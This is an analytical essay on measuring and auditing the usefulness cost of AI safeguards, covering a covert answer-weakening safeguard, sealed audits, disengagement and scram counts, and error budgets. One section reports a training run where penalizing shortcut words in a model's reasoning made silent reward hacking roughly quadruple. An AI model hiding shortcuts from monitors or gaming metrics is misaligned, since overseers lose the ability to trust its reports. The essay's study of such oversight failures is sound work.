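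A product team that wants to remove a safeguard benefits from making the loss of usefulness look large. It can count every automatic retry as a separate loss, or quote whichever test came out worst. In June 2026, such a team could have quoted the 37.6-point drop Vals AI reported for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, while a colleague defending the safeguards could have quoted the equally accurate 0.2-point drop on Vals AI's main index.

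Operators, who decide on the spot whether to stop a system, also have an incentive to hesitate if their managers judge them by the number of stops. This is the most dangerous of these incentives because it changes what the system does as well as what the company reports.

A model whose training rewards a low count may also learn ways to lower it that its developers never intended.

### Weakened answers at the launch of Fable 5

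Customers could not measure how much usefulness they lost to Fable 5's silent restriction on advanced AI development, which Anthropic made visible after protests. According to the original system card, which Willison quoted at length, Fable 5 would answer the affected requests itself, but less well, rather than fall back to another model. Some press reports instead described the restriction as a hidden switch to a weaker model. Anthropic's methods included altering the prompt, applying a small amount of extra training, and using steering vectors, which shift a model's internal activity while it works.

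This safeguard was worse than a hidden switch for anyone measuring its cost, because the logs would have shown Fable 5 every time. Anthropic disclosed that early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, which would be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes.

Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Anthropic disclosed the policy on page 13 of the system card on launch day. However, users couldn't see when the policy affected them. Critics worried that academics would no longer be able to benchmark the model, since a poor score might be due to the safeguard.

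Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard on 11 June, when it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic had thought it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly, release the model sooner and affect very few people by mistake. It warned that the visible version would produce more false positives until its classifiers improved.

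This is a serious argument about usefulness, and a count of interventions would support it. Anthropic estimates that the hidden safeguard would affect 0.03% of traffic, or 3 requests in 10,000. If the visible one diverted 10 in 10,000, the hidden safeguard would affect less than a third as many requests. But a researcher who sees a notice might lose ten minutes finding another tool, while one who gets a subtly worse answer might spend an hour looking for a fault in their own code. On those guesses, researchers would lose 180 minutes per 10,000 requests to the hidden safeguard and 100 to the visible one. Hidden weakening also affects people whose answers are fine, because they can't tell that their answers haven't been weakened.

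The blogger mkotlikov also points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that the 0.03% figure measured how often the safeguard acted, not how often it acted wrongly. Users can't report mistakes they don't notice, so the hidden version also deprived Anthropic of reports that could have helped it find errors. With the visible version, Anthropic invited users to report mistaken flags through a feedback command, a thumbs-down button and an appeal form.

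The dispute also concerned Anthropic's motives. The company said it was concerned about speeding up rivals whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quoted former White House adviser Dean Ball, who thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* compared the restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to build competing products. Neither criticism proves that Anthropic acted in bad faith, but a safeguard that also hampers competitors needs more outside checking than one that only loses its developer money.

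The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why these requests didn't go through a classifier with a visible fallback, as biology requests did. Anthropic adopted that arrangement within two days of the launch. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

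The reversal would have made Anthropic's fallback rate look worse. Hidden interventions had not counted as fallbacks, but visible ones did, and there were going to be more of them. A customer who judged Anthropic by that rate alone would have penalised it for becoming more honest. The revised system card's changelog records that the safeguard changed, but the card dropped the 0.03% estimate and now says only that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research".

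### Penalties that push a problem out of sight

A penalty on visible behaviour can hide a problem without solving it, as measured in a Google training run. Models in training sometimes take shortcuts, which means they get a good grade without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to one model's written reasoning.

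Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If shortcuts increased as much as the signs of them did, it would have taken 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the words would have reported a 61% improvement.

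This was a small run and not part of any production model. In a comparable run after Google fixed the problem, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty was probably the cause. A company that loses customers only over visible refusals has a similar incentive, although companies don't learn the way models do.

### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

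California's rules for testing self-driving cars, which took effect in 2014, required companies to count safety interventions. Each year, a company testing with a human driver had to report its disengagements. The rules defined a disengagement as a switch out of self-driving mode because the system had detected a failure or because the driver had to take control immediately for safety.

The second half of that definition leaves a lot of room for judgement. Google's first report covered 424,331 miles up to November 2015 and listed 341 disengagements, or one every 1,244 miles. Google said its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It replayed drivers' takeovers in a simulator to judge whether the car would have behaved safely if the driver had not intervened. This was probably more informative than counting every takeover, but it meant Google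 decided which events went into a figure that journalists would use to rank it.

Other companies counted very differently. In the reports for 2018, Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had one disengagement about every 11,000 miles, while Apple had one about every 1.1 miles. Waymo's cars were surely better, but not 10,000 times better. Apple had been reporting practically every takeover. Partway through the year it began counting "important disengagements" separately, and had one of those about every 2,000 miles.

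A company can also improve its disengagement rate without changing its software, by driving more of its miles on quiet suburban streets. Rates based on only a few disengagements are also imprecise. In 2019, the Chinese company Baidu ranked first, with one disengagement every 18,050 miles, ahead of Waymo with one every 13,219. But Baidu had only six disengagements, so its true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 8,000 miles to one in 49,000.

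The bigger concern is that a test driver who knows every takeover will go into a public table has a reason to wait another second before taking over. Google wrote in its first report that its objective was not to minimise disengagements. In 2020, Kyle Vogt, a founder of the self-driving company Cruise, called it a myth that the figure shows whether a car is ready for commercial use. California also collected reports of collisions, but press rankings usually relied on disengagements alone. In 2025, the state proposed rules that would make companies report other events as well, such as hard braking and vehicles stuck in the road.

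An AI company's intervention rate has much the same weaknesses. The company decides what counts as an intervention, the mix of work affects the rate, and the people who could make interventions know that someone is counting them.

### Shutdown counts at nuclear plants

Hesitation is more dangerous in a nuclear control room than in a test car. In 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began scoring reactors partly on their unplanned scrams, which are sudden shutdowns that nobody scheduled:

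score = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours the reactor was running

Seven thousand hours is about 80% of a year, so the score is close to a yearly count. A reactor with two scrams in 8,000 running hours scores 1.75. The regulator watches a reactor more closely if its score is above 3.

The count includes both automatic scrams and those that operators start by hand. People in the industry worried that this would discourage operators from shutting a reactor down. An operator who sees a pump failing, and knows that the plant is already near the limit, might wait to see whether the pump recovers. In response, the commission tried out a reworded count but kept manual scrams in it. For years, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, counted only automatic scrams, so that a cautious decision would not hurt a plant's record. Under that rule, an operator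 who expects an automatic shutdown can keep it out of the figures by shutting the reactor down by hand first.

The commission's system reduces the pressure in other ways. Its threshold allows a few scrams a year, so a single prudent shutdown normally has no consequences. A separate indicator has counted unplanned power changes of more than 20%, which catches plants that avoid a scram by powering down gradually. But it left out changes that began more than 72 hours after the plant discovered the fault, which gave a plant that had found a fault two days earlier a reason to keep running for another day.

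AI companies could copy the better parts of this. They could give staff who have the authority to halt a model a set number of halts that don't count against them. They could also publish the numbers of halts, refusals, fallbacks and weakened answers together, so that avoiding one of these would usually show up as an increase in another.

### Whether publishing the cost weakens safeguards

The worry about reactor operators suggests an objection to publishing usefulness costs at all. Every block raises the published cost, but no figure includes the disasters that blocks prevent. If customers and journalists compare companies by how rarely their safeguards intervene, the easiest response is to block fewer dangerous requests.

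The usual reply is that companies should report the cost beside a measure of safety. Suppose a company can run a classifier at either of two settings:

| Setting | Harmless requests stopped | Dangerous test requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.5% | 1% |
| Loose | 0.2% | 5% |

Moving from the strict setting to the loose one cuts the published loss of usefulness by 60%. Readers need the last column to see that the company also misses five times as many dangerous requests.

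A company can also game the safety column, particularly if it writes its own test requests. Safety is also harder to measure, because truly dangerous requests are rare in ordinary traffic, and a detailed list of misses could help people who want to misuse the model. One solution is to have an outside body choose the test requests, keep them secret and set a minimum share that the classifier must catch. Customers would then compare the loss of usefulness only between systems that meet the minimum, so the company could not gain by dropping below it.

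Some pressure would remain, since users complain about blocks every day. Keeping the figures secret wouldn't remove it, because the product team would still have them and would use them in arguments, and nobody outside the company could check them.

### A penalty for misdeclaring the mix of uses

Publishing both columns helps only if the figures are accurate. deVadoss, cited earlier on the cost of human fallbacks, also analysed how an outside auditor could get accurate figures from a company that gains by distorting them.

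In deVadoss's main set-up, a company wants a certificate that its AI system fails on fewer than 5% of tasks. An auditor checks 400 tasks and grants the certificate if the system fails on 11 or fewer. That threshold is 2.75%, set below 5% to allow for luck, so that a system with a true failure rate of 5% would pass at most 2.5% of the time. For usefulness, a "failure" could mean a legitimate request that the safeguards stopped or that got a worse answer because of them.

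The audit is weakest in its choice of tasks, because the auditor draws them to match the mix of uses the company declares. Suppose half of a system's real requests are about coding, with a 1% failure rate, and half are about biology, with a 10% failure rate. Its overall failure rate is 5.5%, and it would pass an audit based on its true mix less than 1% of the time. If the company declares that 90% of requests are about coding, the expected failure rate in the audit drops to 1.9%, and the system would pass more than 90% of the time.

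deVadoss's remedy is to compare the declared mix with real traffic and charge the company for the difference. For each real request, the auditor calculates:

score = Σ (declared share of use j − 1 if the request was of use j, or 0 if not)²

where Σ means a sum over all the kinds of use. The company pays the average score multiplied by a penalty weight, λ. On average, this score is lowest when the company declares the true mix.

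In the example, the true declaration of 50% coding and 50% biology scores 0.5 on every request. A false declaration of 90% coding and 10% biology scores 0.02 on each coding request and 1.62 on each biology request, for an average of 0.82, which is 0.32 higher. If the certificate is worth $1 million and λ is $3 million, the lie costs an extra $960,000 and raises the expected value of the certificate by about $910,000, for a net loss of about $50,000.

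A smaller lie is still profitable. Declaring 51% coding adds only 0.0002 to the score, which costs $600, but the slightly better chance of passing is worth about $1,300. Raising λ to $30 million makes that lie unprofitable, but then declaring 50.1% costs $60 and gains about $130. As a lie gets smaller, the gain shrinks in proportion to its size, but the penalty shrinks with the square of its size. So no finite penalty can guarantee an exactly honest declaration whenever a small change in the declared mix can improve the chance of passing.

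The penalty can limit how much a lie hides:

hidden failure rate ≤ ½ × (highest failure rate − lowest) × √(number of uses × V ÷ λ)

Here V is the value of the certificate. With λ at $3 million, the limit in the example is 3.7 percentage points, which isn't very reassuring. Making λ a hundred times larger cuts the limit to 0.37 points.

This is a worst case, and a moderate penalty did much better in deVadoss's simulation of 500 deployments, each with eight kinds of use. Without a penalty, the company declared its mix of uses truthfully in only 2.4% of deployments, and systems that should have failed were certified 46% of the time. With the penalty weight λ at ten times the certificate's value, the company was truthful in 88% of deployments, and systems that should have failed were certified only 0.2% of the time, about as often as under complete honesty. Full honesty in one deployment would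 have required λ to be 939 times the certificate's value, so a regulator could reasonably accept lies too small to matter.

### Sealed audits of real traffic

Even with the right mix of tasks, an audit can mislead if the system or its operator can recognise the test. A company might relax its safeguards for an account that it knows belongs to an auditor. deVadoss proposes a sealed audit, which takes its sample from real traffic:

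1. Before the audit period starts, the auditor chooses at random which of the coming requests to check.
2. The auditor publishes a cryptographic commitment to that list. It works like a sealed envelope, since nobody can read the list early and the auditor can't change it later.
3. The system handles all requests as usual, with no sign of which ones are in the sample.
4. Afterwards, an independent judge decides whether each sampled request got good service.
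5. The auditor reveals the list, so that anyone can check it against the commitment.

Neither the company nor the model can identify the sampled requests, so neither can treat them differently. The failure rate in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true rate.

deVadoss compared this with an ordinary audit of a system that really fails on 6% of tasks and so should not get the certificate. The system is assumed to fail 60% less often on tasks it recognises as tests:

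| Type of audit | Chance of wrongly passing |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, system recognises every test | 74% |
| Ordinary, system recognises half of the tests | 8.7% |
| Sealed | 0.2% |

The same sample can be used to score the auditors. An auditor who certified a failure rate of r gets a penalty of (r − 1)² for each failure and r² for each success. The average penalty is lowest when r is the true rate. If the true rate is 6%, an auditor who reported 6% would get a lower total penalty than one who reported 2.4% in about 19 of every 20 samples of 400.

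A sealed audit could have detected the hidden weakening of Fable 5's answers if the judge could rerun the sampled requests without the safeguard and compare the results. The safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, so a sample of 400 requests would have only an 11% chance of including an affected one, and a 95% chance would take about 10,000 requests. Proving that the safeguard, rather than chance, made an answer worse would take an even larger sample.

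### The price of a guarantee for a small group

Safeguards often hurt small groups most, and an audit of all users reveals very little about those groups. In one of deVadoss's examples, a group with 1% of the traffic has a failure rate of 15%, three times the limit, while everyone else has a rate of 2%. The overall rate is 2.13%. An audit of 400 requests certifies the system 85% of the time, and an audit of 1,600 almost always does. A larger audit doesn't make the group's problem easier to detect, because it measures the overall average more precisely and that average is within the limit.

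A sample of 400 contains only about four requests from this group. Even with no failures at all, an auditor would need 72 requests from the group to show at the same level of confidence that its rate was below 5%. To have an 80% chance of certifying a group that really is getting acceptable service, deVadoss calculates that the auditor needs 312. If the auditor samples from all traffic, the total is:

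312 ÷ 0.01 = 31,200 requests

A guarantee for a group with 1% of the traffic requires a sample about 100 times as large as one drawn from that group alone. For a group with 10%, such as the users of a popular coding tool, the sample must be ten times as large, or 3,120.

The audit may cost less in practice, because most of the expense is in judging requests, and an auditor who could pick out the group's requests automatically would have to judge only 312. But the sorting must be independent of the company, which could otherwise leave blocked biologists out of the "biology" group. The auditor also has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because it is always possible to define a group afterward that makes the safeguards look good or bad. Guarantees for many groups at once require stricter tests, and therefore a larger sample from each group.

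### Who judges the outcomes

deVadoss leaves open who should judge the sampled requests. A company that controls the judging can defeat a sealed audit without knowing the sample in advance. In the audit of 400, a system with a true failure rate of 6% has about 24 failures, so a friendly judge needs to excuse only 13 of them to get it down to 11. With AI safeguards, an excuse is easy to find, because the judge only has to decide that a request was suspicious enough to block.

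An independent judge would need enough expertise to tell vaccine research from weapons research, and would have to read people's private requests. Judges with that expertise often work for laboratories that use the models, and may want looser safeguards. Having two judges work separately and publishing how often they agree would at least show how much the results depend on opinion. The judges' work must also stay hidden from the company and the model during the audit, because a sudden request for one customer's records would reveal part of the sample.

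Access to the traffic is another difficulty. deVadoss suggests that cloud platforms and app stores could observe the real mix of uses, but does not say who would oversee them. They also see little of what happens in an AI company's own apps, where the company that wants the certificate holds the only complete logs.

Real traffic also changes in response to the safeguards. If a company blocks biology questions for three months, many biologists leave, and the next audit contains few biology requests. The company can then declare its mix of requests truthfully, pass a sealed audit and report little loss of usefulness, even though the safeguards drove away the people they affected most. deVadoss acknowledges that the method does not account for uses that shift with the system's own policy. An auditor could partly correct for this by also using the mix of requests from before the safeguards, or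 from a similar model without them.

As a next step beyond simulations, deVadoss proposes a sealed audit of a working software agent whose results a program can check, which would avoid the problem of human judgement. A program cannot check in the same way whether a request for help with a virus deserved an answer.

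## One month of use reported in several ways

This section compares the measures using an invented log for one month. People used an AI model in 1,000 sessions, each an hour long with 20 evenly spaced turns. Fifty sessions were about biology, and in 40 of those a safeguard switched the second half of the conversation to a fallback model. An hour on the fallback is worth 70% of an hour on the main model. None of the other 950 sessions switched models, but agents in coding sessions stopped 200 times, for six minutes each, to wait for approval.

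### Six headlines from one log

| Headline | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that trigger a switch | 40 ÷ 20,000 | 0.2% |
| Sessions with a switch | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4% |
| Time on the fallback | 20 hours ÷ 1,000 hours | 2% |
| Equivalent lost hours | 20 × 0.3 = 6 hours | 0.6% |
| Equivalent lost hours plus waiting | 6 + 20 = 26 hours | 2.6% |
| Biology sessions with a switch | 40 ÷ 50 | 80% |

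The highest figure is 400 times the lowest, and a company could truthfully publish either. The fallback's share of turns is also 2% (400 of 20,000), because the turns are evenly spaced.

Waiting accounts for 20 of the 26 lost hours, so a team that looked only at fallbacks would be working on the smaller problem. But the 20-hour figure is based on the harsh assumption that nobody gets anything done while an agent waits. If people filled the time with other work that was half as valuable, waiting would account for 10 lost hours and the total would be 16 hours, or 1.6%. The 26-hour total also depends on waits and fallback time never overlapping. If all the waits had come during fallback time, the total would be 20 hours, or 2%, because it makes no difference which model is idle.

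The overall figure of 0.6% doesn't show that the whole loss fell on 40 sessions, each of which lost the equivalent of nine minutes. Spread over all 1,000 sessions, the same six hours would come to 22 seconds each, which hardly anyone would notice. *The S3 SLA is broken (and how to fix it)* (2009), a blog post by a customer who ran a backup service on Amazon's storage, describes a real case of both patterns. For about half an hour, every attempt to save data failed, so the backup service couldn't store anything. Two days later the failure rate rose to about 1% and stayed there for days, which did no harm because the software tried again. Under Amazon's service agreement, the two episodes counted as equally severe. The post proposed counting only the five-minute periods in which many requests failed. The nearest equivalent here would be to report that 4% of sessions lost at least a tenth of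 their value.

### Manipulating the log

None of the following changes makes users any better off.

| Change | Turns that switch | Sessions with a switch | Time on fallback | Equivalent loss | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 4% | 2% | 0.6% | – |
| Split every session at its midpoint | 0.2% | 2% | 2% | 0.6% | Average session falls from 60 minutes to 30 |
| Double the turns with trivial ones | 0.1% | 4% | 2% | 0.6% | Turns per hour rise from 20 to 40 |
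| Biology users leave | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Biology sessions fall from 50 to none |
| Value the fallback at 90% | 0.2% | 4% | 2% | 0.2% | Equivalent loss compared with time on fallback |
| Weaken answers silently | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Rerunning a sample of answers |

Splitting sessions works so well here because the switch to the fallback falls exactly on the boundary. If the switch had come at turn 8, the second half of each split session would have started on the fallback. Counting sessions in which a safeguard acted would still give 2%, but counting sessions with any answer from the fallback would give 80 out of 2,000, or 4%. The second definition is therefore harder to game.

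The trivial turns could be automatic status checks that take almost no time, so they don't change the time share. But a company can also inflate the total time. If status checks kept 125 sessions open overnight for an extra eight hours each, the log would gain 1,000 hours on the main model, and the share of time on the fallback would halve to 1%. Hauer and colleagues found it invaluable to record the type of each operation, which lets an analyst exclude the status checks.

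Some real agreements dilute the error rate with idle time. AWS's *Amazon S3 Service Level Agreement* averages a customer's error rate over every five-minute interval in the month, and assumes a rate of zero for any interval in which the customer made no requests. If a customer needed the service for 20 hours in a 720-hour month and got nothing but errors for 10 of them, they would lose half of their working time, but uptime under this rule would still be 98.6%.

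The departure of the biology users is the only change that needs no action by the company, and it makes the figures look better than any other change does. It is also plausible. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to AI models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. This is one person's account, and his company may well benefit when customers spread their requests across models. Still, a company should also calculate its figures for last month's mix of work, so that losing users doesn't make them look better. In the invented log, biology would keep its old weight of 5% and its old switch rate of 80%, and the session figure would stay at 4%. The old switch rate will eventually go out of date if no biology users are left to measure it from.

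Readers can easily spot a change in the fallback's value if the company publishes both the equivalent loss and the time. Dividing the loss by the time gives 0.3 in the honest report and 0.1 in the flattering one, which reveals the assumed value. Readers who disagree with that value can use their own. At a value of 50%, the loss would be 1%.

Silent degradation produces the same row of zeros as the biologists leaving. If, in the second half of each of those 40 sessions, the main model gave deliberately weaker answers, also worth 70% of normal ones, users would still lose six hours. The number of biology sessions would stay at 50, which rules out the biologists' departure as the explanation for the zeros, but proving that the answers got worse takes a sealed audit. A random sample of all sessions would need a little over 70 for a 95% chance of including a weakened one, whereas two would be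 enough if the sample were drawn only from biology sessions.

Tracking complaints can be an easier way to spot a problem. Google's *Implementing SLOs*, a guide to setting service level objectives (reliability targets), recommends comparing the number of support tickets each day with the recorded loss of service. In its example, one day had 40 tickets and no recorded loss. A day like that justifies checking whether a safeguard is weakening answers, though it doesn't prove it, since people also complain about other things, such as prices.

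### The measures against the four tests

A good figure measures what users experience, changes in proportion to it, helps engineers find the cause and is hard to game, but none of the six headlines meets all four criteria.

| Headline | Meaningful | Proportional | Actionable | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% of turns | Hardly, since one switch affects ten turns | No, ignores duration | Only with causes attached | No, extra turns dilute it |
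| 4% of sessions | Partly | No, ignores duration | Only with causes attached | No, depends on session length |
| 2% of time | Yes, for fallbacks | For duration, but not severity | Partly, shows if switches last too long | Fairly, but idle time can dilute it |
| 0.6% equivalent loss | Yes, if the fallback's value is right | Yes | Partly | No, the value is a judgement |
| 2.6% with waiting | Yes, the most complete | Yes | Yes, if split into its parts | No, adds a judgement about waiting |
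| 80% of biology sessions | Yes, for biologists | No, ignores duration | Yes, points to one classifier | Partly, depends on who sorts the sessions |

If a company publishes only one of these figures, the share of time on the fallback is probably the safest choice, because it needs no estimate of value and doesn't change when someone redefines a session. But it would leave out all 20 hours of waiting and wouldn't show how biologists were affected. Reporting it by field, alongside the waiting hours, fixes both problems. Biologists spent 40% of their time on the fallback and lost the equivalent of 12% of their hours, while everyone else lost nothing to fallbacks.

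### What a company has to publish

An outsider could recompute every headline from a small table of counts:

| | Biology | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 50 | 950 |
| Turns | 1,000 | 19,000 |
| Active hours | 50 | 950 |
| Switches | 40 | 0 |
| Sessions with any fallback answer | 40 | 0 |
| Hours on the fallback | 20 | 0 |
| Hours waiting for approval | 0 | 20 |
| Hours both waiting and on the fallback | 0 | 0 |
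| Value of a fallback hour | 0.7 | Not needed |

A real report would need more columns for other fields, and rows for hours with no model and for refusals by cause. It would also need the total number of users and the number who lost more than, say, a tenth of their hours. The table can't show whether the 40 switches affected 40 people once each or two people 20 times each. Google warns that customers who send very few requests tend to score either 100% or very badly by luck, so the count of badly affected users should leave out people who hardly used the model.

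Counts matter more than percentages here. Anthropic has published a session rate and percentage decreases for Fable's safeguards, but these figures are not enough to fill in any cell of the table.

An AI company can publish counts without publishing anyone's conversations. Once Hauer and colleagues had labelled each user's time, they needed to keep only the running totals of good and bad minutes. A company could do the same for each field of work. Sorting sessions by field requires a system that reads them, but classifiers already do that.

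Readers can't interpret the counts without knowing what ends a session, which turns count, and how long a gap can be before the user is considered inactive. When one of these rules changes, the company should calculate one month's figures under both the old and new rules. In the split log, readers would then see 4% and 2% for the same month and know that the apparent improvement came from the rule change. The company should also give its evidence for the value of 0.7, such as how many tasks it replayed on both models and who judged the results. Google asks its teams to document whether a target came from data or a guess, so that later engineers don't mistake one for the other.

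Finally, outsiders must be able to trust the counts. AWS requires customers to submit their own request logs when they claim compensation, which gives large customers an independent record. Users of a chat app usually keep no such log, so they have to rely on an audit.

### Error budgets

Accurate figures don't settle how much loss is too much. Google's reliability engineers handle that question with an error budget, an agreed amount of failure that triggers action once a team has spent it:

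error budget = 100% − target

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service with a target of 99.9%. If the service receives a million requests in four weeks, its budget is 1,000 errors. If it exceeds that budget, the team stops all releases except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent problems until it meets the target again. The team must also write a review of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget, including at least one urgent action to address the cause.

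Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that Google judges developers largely on how quickly they release features and reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails, so the two groups tend to disagree about how much caution is enough. The budget is meant to settle this disagreement. Once both groups have agreed on it, developers who want to launch something have their own reason to prevent failures. An automatic monitoring system counts the failures to keep the count neutral.

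The target also limits caution. Google wants a service to beat its target, but not by much, because extra reliability that users don't notice takes time away from features they would notice.

### The case for a usefulness budget

Staff who run safeguards and staff who sell the model have much the same argument. A budget would let them negotiate the total once instead of arguing over each block. It would also let safety staff use whatever is left. If a company sets its budget at 2.5% of active hours, safeguards can take up 25 hours in the invented log. Cutting each approval wait from six minutes to five would reduce the total loss to 22.7 hours, and the safety team could use the remaining 2.3 hours for 28 more approvals without justifying each one.

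A second argument for limiting needless interventions comes from industrial plants, which already have to limit spurious trips. In *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, Ye (2020) warns that operators may stop trusting a system that keeps tripping and bypass it, sometimes permanently. Some users of coding agents have similarly turned off every permission check. Limiting needless interventions can therefore help keep a safeguard in use.

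A spent budget can also lead to improvements, like the more precise biology classifier that Anthropic introduced in August. That classifier took weeks to develop, so a company on a four-week budget could have overspent twice before it was ready. A team doesn't have to freeze new features in the meantime. Google Cloud (2018) calls that a last resort and suggests first agreeing to move some of the team's time from features to reliability.

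### The danger of a spent budget

With a 25-hour budget, the invented log is one hour over. The team has at least three ways to get back under it:

| Response | Total loss | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer approval requests in five minutes | 22.7 hours | Agents spend less time idle |
| Value the fallback at 90% | 22 hours | Nothing |
| Switch off the biology classifier | 20 hours | Dangerous requests reach the main model |

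The worst response gets the best score and is also the quickest, and the team could defend it by citing a rule everyone had agreed to. Like any figure for usefulness cost, the budget leaves out the attacks a classifier prevents.

Copying Google's policy word for word would make this worse. Google freezes releases because changes cause roughly 70% of its outages, according to Thurgood. When safeguards cause the loss, new safeguards are the changes that use up the budget, so the copied policy would freeze them. Once the budget was used up, the policy would have blocked a change like Anthropic's July cybersecurity classifier unless Thurgood's exception for security fixes covered it.

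Google's practice suggests why the exception should be broad. Google compares an address book that sometimes fails to show profile pictures with one that shows a user's private contacts to someone else. It considers taking the whole service down appropriate in the second case, regardless of the effect on availability. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, members of Google's reliability team wrote that some losses, such as privacy breaches, now need "error budgets of zero". Helping someone build a biological weapon surely belongs in that category. Even if a company agrees to lose 25 hours of usefulness a month, it can't sensibly trade a few of those hours for a small number of such failures.

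Plants avoid the trade by setting separate requirements for safety and for needless shutdowns. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* that safer designs tend to trip needlessly more often. But an engineer whose design exceeds the limit on needless shutdowns still has to meet the safety requirement, so they have to find a better design, such as one that requires two of three sensors to agree. For an AI company, the safety requirement could be a minimum catch rate that the product team has no power to change. Switching off the biology classifier would then violate that requirement, no matter how many hours it saved.

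A single budget for everyone can also hide a small group's loss. If the company allowed fallbacks for 1% of all hours, users would have used only six of the ten hours allowed. A separate allowance of 5% for biology would be 2.5 hours, and biologists would have used more than twice that. Google already sets different targets for different groups of customers, so separate budgets by field would have a precedent.

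Whether the month stays within a failure limit depends on what the company counts and how it rates severity. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a failure budget for AI systems in which a critical failure counts as 3 points, a medium one as 1 and a low one as 0.5. A customer-facing system is allowed 5 points per 1,000 requests. The invented log has two switches to the fallback per 1,000 turns, which would total 2 points if they were rated medium and 6 if they were rated critical. Counting every turn on the fallback instead gives 20 per 1,000, which exceeds the budget at 10 points even if all are rated low.

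Thurgood partly deals with this by requiring the team to act if mislabelled errors hid a missed target. But disagreements about the count go to the chief technology officer, which is reasonable for a game. At an AI company, that executive may be responsible for releasing the next model, so disputes about safeguards should go to someone without that responsibility.

Staff who halt a dangerous system need some protection, as reactor operators do, so the company should publish the hours lost to halts but leave them out of the budget. Somebody could abuse this exclusion, but slightly overstating usefulness does much less harm than halting a dangerous system late.

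An article in USENIX's magazine describes error budgets as data for asking better questions. Using them that way is safer here than treating them as automatic commands. If the company goes over budget, it should have to find out which safeguard used the hours and assign engineers to make it more precise. Any proposal to loosen the safeguard should go through the same safety review as in a month with hours to spare.
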